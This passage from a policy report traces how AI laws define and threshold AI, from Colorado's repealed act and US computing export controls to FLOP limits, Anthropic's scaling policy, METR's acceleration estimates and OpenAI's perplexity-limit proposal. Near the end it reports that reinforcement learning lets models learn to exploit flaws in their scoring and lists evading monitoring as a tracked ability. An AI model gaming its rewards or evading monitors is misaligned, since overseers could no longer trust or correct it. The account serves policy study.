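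The delay will last longer for some systems than the table shows. A company that lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore be exempt for years, though software that its maker keeps rebuilding would lose the exemption sooner. Systems that public authorities use must comply by August 2030 in any case.

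### Colorado repeals before it begins

Colorado's 2024 Act, the first comprehensive AI statute in the United States, also combined a definition of AI with a list of uses, but it never took effect. It defined AI in nearly the same words as the OECD, then called a system "high-risk" if it made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision about someone, such as one on a job, a loan or a home. Companies that built or used such systems would have had to guard against algorithmic discrimination, assess the system's impact and run a risk-management programme.

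Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act with reservations, warning of a "complex compliance regime", and asked the legislature to revise it. Legislators failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session that summer they agreed only to move the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Elon Musk's company x.AI then sued in federal court, and the state's attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement. Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026.

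Byte Back (2026), a law blog, lists the complaints made about Colorado's 2024 Act from the start: its broad scope, its burden on businesses that adopt AI and uncertainty about how to comply. Scope therefore played a larger part in Colorado than in Europe, but the replacement changed the duties much more than the uses covered. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new statute drops the impact assessments, the risk programmes and the duty of care. Companies must instead tell people that an automated system will play a part in a decision, explain an unfavourable result within 30 days, and offer correction of wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, human review.

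Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), these duties still apply when a system influences a consequential decision. The bill replaces "substantial factor" with "materially influence", meaning that the system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The larger change is that the statute avoids the term "artificial intelligence", as the National Law Review observes. It refers instead to "automated decision-making technology", which is any technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce information for a decision about an individual.

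Under this wording, the bank's logistic regression is covered if it sways lending decisions, because how the bank arrived at the score does not matter. Colorado excludes calculators, and also spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning. But a formula that rejects applicants by itself needs no human analysis, so it also appears to be covered. In Europe, by contrast, the formula is clearly outside the Act and the regression probably is too.

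Colorado is more lenient towards chatbots. A general chatbot is exempt if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use prohibit that use. The European draft guidelines would give such a blanket prohibition much less weight.

The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but x.AI's lawsuit could still delay it because the federal court's order also covers legislation that replaces the 2024 Act. The Senate passed the new law by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, which suggests that few legislators still wanted to defend the old one.

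### Whether to define AI at all

Colorado's second attempt is close to what Schuett recommends. He derives six requirements for a legal definition from European and American legal principles. The definition must be precise and cover neither too much nor too little, and people without expertise should be able to understand it. Officials should be able to apply it with information they normally have, and it should accommodate technical progress. Schuett then assesses existing definitions of AI against these requirements, along with three alternatives: naming techniques, applications or capabilities.

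| Does it meet the requirement? | Definitions of AI | Techniques | Applications | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Definitions of AI cover harmless programs that play games, and some exclude systems that are dangerous because they work badly. If AI means a system that achieves its goals, a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians may not count. Many definitions compare machines with human intelligence, which has no generally accepted definition either.

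Schuett therefore wants lawmakers to start from the risk they hope to reduce and define its main causes. Because each of the three alternatives misses something, he would combine them, as in a rule for facial recognition systems that police use and that developers built with supervised learning. He answers the objection that courts routinely deal with vague words by arguing that "AI" is among the vaguest, and that leaving the problem to judges only changes who has to solve it. Casey and Lemley would accept that but prefer to leave it to judges. Schuett attributes much of this disagreement to legal tradition, since lawyers in continental Europe expect definitions in statutes.

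He describes his grades as judgements, and he gave them before the final text of Article 3(1) existed. Removing the annex made that text somewhat less precise, because it is easier to say which technique a developer used than whether a system infers, but it also made the text more flexible.

One argument for keeping a definition is that EU law must let people know their obligations in advance, a principle Schuett also uses. The OECD adds that governments need a definition as a foundation for legislation, and that a shared one lets different countries' rules work together. A company selling in several countries could then classify its product once.

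These benefits are real for clear cases such as the language-model agent but weaker for the bank. Guidelines that rule out any "automatic determination" give the bank's lawyers little to rely on. Jurisdictions that adopt the same text may read it differently, since the exclusion of long-established methods comes from the Commission's guidance and not from the OECD's definition. They may also stop using it, as Colorado did when it abandoned the OECD's wording two years after adopting it in 2024. Rules can give advance notice without defining AI, because a lender can tell that it is scoring borrowers at least as easily as it can tell that its software infers.

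### The AI definitions on the five tests

The definition in Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act covers new versions of the technology well. It easily covers the agents of 2026, whereas the OECD's phrase about human-defined objectives lasted only four years. The Act's list of uses has been less adaptable. It did not cover systems with no particular use, so negotiators had to add a chapter on models before the Act became law.

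The EU has not amended the definition of "AI system" in Article 3(1) of the AI Act since adopting it, but the definition has had little time to go out of date. The Act's definition of "safety component", which determines whether heavy duties apply to some products, needed rewriting within two years. Colorado repealed its entire AI Act before any of its duties took effect.

A company might avoid the European rules by choosing an older statistical method. This could be good if it leads banks to use formulas that people can inspect, but it removes the Act's safeguards without necessarily making decisions fairer. The choice of method makes little difference under Colorado's new wording. To avoid the rules there, a company would have to keep the software from affecting the outcome, which is closer to removing the risk.

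Colorado replaced the law before any court had ruled on x.AI's challenge. In Europe, the disputes most likely to test the definition will not arise until the high-risk duties apply.

Both laws were designed to prevent harm by requiring checks before anyone used a system on the public. By December 2026, neither law's checks had yet applied to any hiring tool or credit score.

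## Limits on computing power, from export controls to AI laws, 1990s–2026

Under Europe's AI Act, the extra duties for makers of the most powerful models usually begin at a set amount of computation. The United States has used similar limits since the early 1990s to decide which computers, and later which chips, companies may sell abroad. These export controls provide more than thirty years of experience to compare with the few years of AI law.

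### Supercomputers and MTOPS

American officials did not want certain countries to buy computers that could help them design nuclear weapons. They could rarely check what a buyer did with a machine, so they used its speed as a proxy for the danger. They measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which is roughly how much arithmetic the processors could do if nothing slowed them down. GAO's *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by Congress's auditors, notes that a higher figure means more raw speed but does not show how well a machine does a given job.

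*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the limits, which from 1996 depended on the destination. Close allies needed no licence, and countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing. The later figures in the table are for civilian buyers in a group that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

| Date of change | Exports above this level needed a licence (MTOPS) |
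|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years because ordinary computers kept catching up with it. By 2004 a new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 rule many office machines would have needed a licence. The 2002 limit matched the speed of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. After the 1996 change alone, licence applications fell from 459 in the 1995 fiscal year to 125 in 1997, according to the GAO.

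In *Export Controls: More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes* (2002), a report on the 2002 increase, GAO's auditors complained that officials were setting the limit by what was on the market, without working out which military uses they needed to prevent. The complaint is serious because the computing a weapon designer needs does not grow when desktops get faster. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a machine rated at 958 MTOPS. From 1996, even a military buyer in China could get a machine twice as fast without a licence. The counterargument, which officials found hard to answer, is that nobody can enforce a ban on something any shop sells.

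Buyers could also get round any limit on single machines by linking many small ones. The 2001 rule that raised the limit to 85,000, reproduced by vLex, lists this clustering of personal computers as one of its reasons.

In 1997 Congress made the number harder to change by writing a level of 2,000 MTOPS into a statute on exports to the China and Russia group (CounselStack, *50 U.S.C. Chapter 56*). The President could raise the level only after justifying the change to Congress and waiting six months, which Congress later cut to 60 days. By January 2001 President Clinton wanted to end the controls on computers altogether, saying there was no meaningful standard to base them on, but the statute obliged him to keep them. Another number was forgotten, and a clause on licence applications still referred to 500 MTOPS years after the main limit had passed it.

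### A better formula

The United States replaced MTOPS in April 2006, after 40 countries that coordinate export controls had agreed on a new measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS gave similar scores to clusters of cheap processors and to vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and mattered more for national security. MTOPS also counted arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap chips could by then do quickly for sound and video, so it could overstate a machine's ability to do scientific computing by a factor of two.

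The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only 64-bit arithmetic and multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, which vector machines reached at a peak of 0.83 trillion operations per second and other machines at 2.5 trillion.

That made the proxy more accurate, but it still became outdated. In December 2009 the same group of governments agreed to raise the new limit, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

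### Chips built to fit

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of the chips that companies use to train AI. A chip needed a licence if its performance score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The A100, a chip from the leading maker, Nvidia, could do 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. It therefore scored 4,992, and it could exchange data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

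Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which matched the A100's computing performance but had a slower link of 400 gigabytes per second. It then cut the link speed of its next chip, the H100, and sold the result as the H800. The H800's computing performance was more than three times the 2022 limit, but the chip was still legal to export because its link was too slow to meet the rule's second condition.

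A year later the Bureau dropped the link condition and added a measure of performance per square millimetre, so that companies could not get round the score by using many small, dense chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368 when the nearest limit for a chip of its density was 2,400. Its memory was faster than the H100's, which helps when running a trained model. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, had warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, and it reversed that decision in July.

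Nvidia kept the H20 under a limit by reducing some of what the limit targeted, as DJI did with its 249-gram drone. The H20 was much weaker for training, so the 2023 limit partly worked. Nvidia had made smaller cuts to the H800.

### Counting the work in a training run

MTOPS and the chip scores measure computing speed, while the FLOP figures in AI laws measure the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

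Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer uses the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to make a prediction, and then works backwards to improve them. Each parameter takes about two operations on the way forward and four on the way back. A rough count is therefore:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. According to DeepSeek's published figures, V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses about 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives an estimated training compute of 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

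The hardware allows a second estimate. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, the chips Nvidia had redesigned for China. Each can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, which comes to about 10²⁵ operations at full speed. Chips in real training runs spend much of their time idle, waiting for data, and the two estimates agree if these ran at about a third of their peak speed.

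The count is fairly objective only among people who agree on how to do it. Someone who wrongly counted all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high and well above Europe's threshold for the most demanding duties.

### Where AI laws drew the line

| Rule | Computation used in training | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Above 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None |
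| EU AI Act, 2024 | Above 10²⁵, presumed to pose systemic risk | The maker may argue otherwise |
| EU guidelines, 2025 | Above 10²³, treated as general-purpose | Can generate text, speech, images or video |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Above 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Above 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed 2025 | Above 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million |

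President Biden's order required developers to report training runs above the limit to the government, along with their safety tests. It also covered computing clusters based on their theoretical speed, much as export controls had done using MTOPS. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when Biden signed the order, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training, so the American limit was meant for its successors. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

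The European limit of 10²⁵ was low enough to include GPT-4. It is also the most flexible of these rules, because exceeding it only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A company can try to show that its model poses no such risk, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model that does. The limit of 10²³, which comes from the Commission's guidelines, only indicates that a model is general-purpose. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training exceeded that limit.

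California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Under California Legislature's *SB 1047*, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the computing limit from 2027. Apart from inflation adjustments, the $100 million cost limit could have changed "only by future legislative action", according to a California Assembly analysis and the wording in Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since small specialised models might prove as dangerous. He also said the bill did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

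Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favoured combining computation with other measures and keeping the limits easy to update. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which uses the same limit of 10²⁶ operations as the bill he had vetoed. His objection to that trigger still applied, but SB 53 imposed lighter duties, mostly publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents.

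The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines the computing power counted under SB 53 to include that used for fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and getting scores for the results. A developer comes under the law as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the limit. The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including that of affiliates. According to a California Assembly analysis, developers who meet only the computing test publish a shorter report. A start-up with billions from investors but little revenue would therefore have the lighter duties, however powerful its model.

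*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, credits SB 53 with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois. But New York's legislature had passed its version in June 2025, months before Newsom signed SB 53. That version measured a developer's size by its spending on computation, and it also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, and they later adopted the revenue test.

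### The argument over the proxy

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for using the amount of computation that goes into training an AI model as a proxy for its risk. More computation has generally produced more capable models, which can do more harm. Developers can estimate the figure before training begins, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. The figure costs little to calculate, and officials can check it against chip purchases and electricity bills. Because computation is expensive, a threshold also leaves small companies and universities alone.

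Heim and Koessler accept that computing power is a crude proxy for risk. They want to use it as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and to base decisions about safeguards on tests of the models themselves. This makes errors less serious, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses the line only has to run some unnecessary tests.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker challenged the link between computation and risk in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Small models often outperformed much larger ones released a year or two earlier, because developers had better data and methods. Techniques applied after the main training run, or while the model is answering, could improve its abilities without adding much to the computation counted. Hooker expected any fixed threshold to become obsolete quickly. If governments still used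 computation, she wanted the threshold to change with the models released each year and to be combined with other indicators of risk.

Hooker's moving limit has the same drawback as ESMA's comparison of order lifetimes, because a developer's status would depend partly on its rivals. It also would not resolve the GAO's complaint about MTOPS, because a limit that follows the market is not tied to any particular danger.

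### What happened to the count

As training becomes more efficient, a fixed limit on computation may eventually miss models with the abilities it was meant to catch. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a level of performance that took 10²⁶ FLOP to reach would take only 10²⁵ a little over two years later.

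Meanwhile the leading developers kept spending more, so more models exceeded the limit. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above 10²⁵. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶. They expected a limit set at a tenth of the largest training run so far to cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

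By late 2026 the best models were trained with roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, cited that figure in opposing a proposed federal limit of 10²⁵, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports. He argued that a limit 100 times below the leading models would burden small developers and help the richest laboratories. DeepSeek estimated that renting chips to train V3 cost about $5.6 million. At the same efficiency, a run of 10²⁵ would cost about $17 million, which supports Sacks's claim that the limit would cover small developers. But a revenue test like California's would exempt most small companies from the heavier duties without changing the limit.

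Changes in method have caused a different problem. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), written before most of these changes had spread, examines ways to raise a model's abilities with less new training computation, such as fine-tuning and reusing an existing model, and recommends ways to close the gaps in the law.

- **Reinforcement learning.** Legislators dealt with this by counting it. The arithmetic is less tidy, because a model may write dozens of attempts at a problem for every one it learns from, and the formula above leaves out the cost of writing them.
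- **Computation at the time of use.** None of the laws in the table counts this. A model that works on a question for an hour can beat a larger one that answers at once. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the exchange rate between training and use may differ from task to task, so a law could not simply convert one into the other.
- **Distillation.** The strong model's training does not count towards the weaker one's total. Europe counts computation that a developer spends on generating training data, which covers part of the gap. A company that learns from a rival's answers adds very little to its own count.

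Under the European guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as training the original did. SB 53 instead counts the computation a developer uses to modify an earlier model toward the total training computation.

Training computation can fail to rank models by ability even within one company. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less of it than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier and was weaker at most tasks. This is good evidence for Hooker's view that a count of computation cannot rank models. It is weaker evidence against using the count as a filter, provided that the limit is low enough to cover both models.

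### Who can move the line

The European Commission can change the EU's 10²⁵ threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament or Council can block. It appears not to have done so. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the law as "designed to evolve", but this means only that the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listed no reports as filed.

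The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Counting computation does better than testing abilities on all three, so the review may well keep FLOP as the measure and change only the threshold.

California may also make the 10²⁶ threshold matter less. In November 2026 Newsom's office published recommendations that include state baseline standards for every AI company (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If legislators agree, developers below the threshold would have duties too. The federal government has a framework for reviewing models but has not released its text, and according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders cannot tell which models it covers.

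### The computing limits on the five tests

FLOP limits cover any kind of model because they do not depend on how it works. They have worked for new training methods as long as legislators counted all the training, but they have worked badly when a model gains ability from other models or while it is in use. MTOPS limits also covered new machines, but eventually they covered office desktops too.

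Regulators raised the MTOPS limit seven times in ten years and then changed the formula. They rewrote the chip limits within a year. None of the AI limits has changed, although the computing used to train the best models has grown from about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to about 10²⁷. The MTOPS changes were a problem mainly because each one followed the market, often with little analysis of what the new level would let a buyer do, and less because there were so many.

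Avoidance has been easiest where a limit decided whether a company could make a sale. Nvidia stood to earn billions of dollars by building the H800 and H20 to fit within export limits. There is no well-documented case of a developer keeping a training run small to escape an AI law, probably because complying is cheap and a weaker model would cost far more in lost customers. Heavier duties would give developers more reason to avoid them, and distillation would be an obvious way to do so.

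American law shields most export-control decisions from ordinary court review, so judges have said little about export limits on computing power. No court appears to have ruled on a FLOP limit either. A number should be easier to defend in court than a word like "dealer", at least when legislators wrote it.

The main advantage of computing limits is that companies can tell early whether a rule applies. An exporter knows a machine's rating before shipping it, and a developer can estimate how much computing a training run will use before paying for it. California issues robotaxi permits later, once there is a car to test.

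## Thresholds set by what an AI model can do, 2023–2026

A capability threshold depends on what a finished AI model can do. Counting the computation used to train a model is easy because it ignores this. Whoever sets a capability threshold names a dangerous ability, such as guiding someone with little scientific training through making a biological weapon. They then choose tests that should reveal the ability and decide in advance which safeguards a developer needs before releasing a model that has it. AI companies have written most of these thresholds for their own models.

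### How one company draws the line

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy matched levels of model ability with required safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

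The 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with its ordinary safeguards if tests put the model far enough below every threshold. If a model had crossed one, Anthropic could release it only with stricter safeguards, and had to test it again to check that it did not need even stricter ones. The stricter set included better protection against theft of the model's parameters, and programs that screen questions and answers as the model writes. In May 2025 Anthropic applied this set to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons, though it had not established that the model had done so.

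Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version relies on published safety goals and regular reports that estimate the risk from all the company's deployed models, and it turns many of the stricter measures into recommendations for the whole industry. In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause even when the policy did not require it, which is much weaker than the original promise.

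One threshold in the policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research, since progress could then become too fast for people to check. Anthropic set the threshold at AI doubling the rate of progress, enough to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean doubling the productivity of researchers or doubling the speed at which models improve. If researchers write code twice as fast but wait just as long for experiments to run, models may improve only a little faster. Anthropic specified in April that it meant the speed at which models improve.

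### Giving the company's line legal effect

GovAI says company frameworks of this kind provided a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Under SB 53, the larger developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version, with reasons, within 30 days.

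Makers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code must sort risks into tiers defined by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

These rules make companies keep promises they wrote themselves. That is better than leaving those promises unenforceable, but a company has less to comply with if it sets its threshold high or words it vaguely.

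The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, even if training used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission should consider, including benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of people using it. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

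The Act's underlying test is whether a model's abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This keeps the category up to date, but it also means the threshold changes with the market, as it did when American officials adjusted their MTOPS limits. A model that would have qualified in 2024 could fall well short in 2026 without having become any safer.

### Did Anthropic cross its own line?

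In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research by a large amount, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated from one of its indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97.

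METR's staff also worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

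Anthropic's threshold concerns only the acceleration that AI causes. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is a 90% increase. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, it has raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. The same calculation gives 1.4 at the bottom of METR's interval and 2.4 at the top, so the data are too imprecise to determine whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The baselines also differ, because the policy compares progress with the rate from 2018 to 2024.

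On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The policy counts acceleration that the company either observes or expects, and Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It therefore did not have to settle whether 1.97 is close enough to 2. But outsiders cannot check an expectation, and a company with more to lose from crossing a threshold could avoid doing so by forecasting less acceleration.

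They could not check much of the other evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

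In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of model use, and METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty people have in judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them by about 19%.

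### OpenAI proposes a single measure

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model's predictions are. The model gives a probability to every possible next word. Suppose it gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually came next. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

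Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, which is 1.39 for the weaker model and 0.69 for the better one. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, even though they help competitors. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes a passage in which Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, was at about 0.90.

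Perplexity has an advantage over FLOP because it reflects improvements in training methods. When a developer finds a more efficient method, the same amount of computation produces a model that predicts text better, so perplexity falls. A METR researcher, speaking personally, made this point in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea. They wrote that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that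 broke the agreement.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it.

His main objection is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, not the reinforcement learning that follows. Two Chinese reports on his article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and 极客慢生活's *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026), give figures for four OpenAI models.

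| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the stronger model.

Kaplan also argued that companies could easily raise their loss without weakening their models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives a probability of zero to every word containing it, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is. A regulator would spot that trick, but subtler ones might work. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) accept that perplexity can be gamed but think it is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing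 safety case. They support a perplexity limit, though they prefer other ways of slowing progress.

Kaplan's third worry is that a limit covering only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model can learn to exploit mistakes in how its developers score it. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

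Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. The study compared 19 models with publicly downloadable parameters released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. If the leading companies' models follow the same pattern, which Ivanov is unsure about, a strict limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. That would still be a substantial slowdown, so the result is a stronger argument against relying on perplexity alone than against using it at all.

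Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, because their models split words into tokens differently. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1/4. If the word is one token, its perplexity is 4. If another company's system splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, the perplexity per token is 2, although the prediction is equally good. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing perplexity per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit. Regulators could correct for this by measuring every model on the same text and averaging over words or characters instead of tokens.

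Kaplan proposed tracking three things besides loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers that worry people, but Anthropic's experience shows that the last is hard to measure.

### Amodei's bill and regulatory capture

Kaplan's measures would fit with legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei opposes a general pause but wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

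The waiting period depends on whether a model counts as "much stronger". Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI made almost no progress as measured by loss but gained 22 points on the capability score. A company facing a wait of up to three months would have good reason to argue for the measure that showed less progress.

David Sacks, who had also opposed a federal limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He was accusing established companies of seeking rules that would protect them from competitors. The accusation has some force against the requirements for assessments and resident evaluators, because these cost a newcomer a larger share of its budget and Anthropic already does much of this work. It is weaker against the waiting period, which would mostly delay the leading companies while the others caught up.

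Some researchers would limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Such a limit again raises the problem of defining which work counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would exclude safety research and some product development, but would rather cover too much than too little. They note that the simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does.

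### Tests that run out

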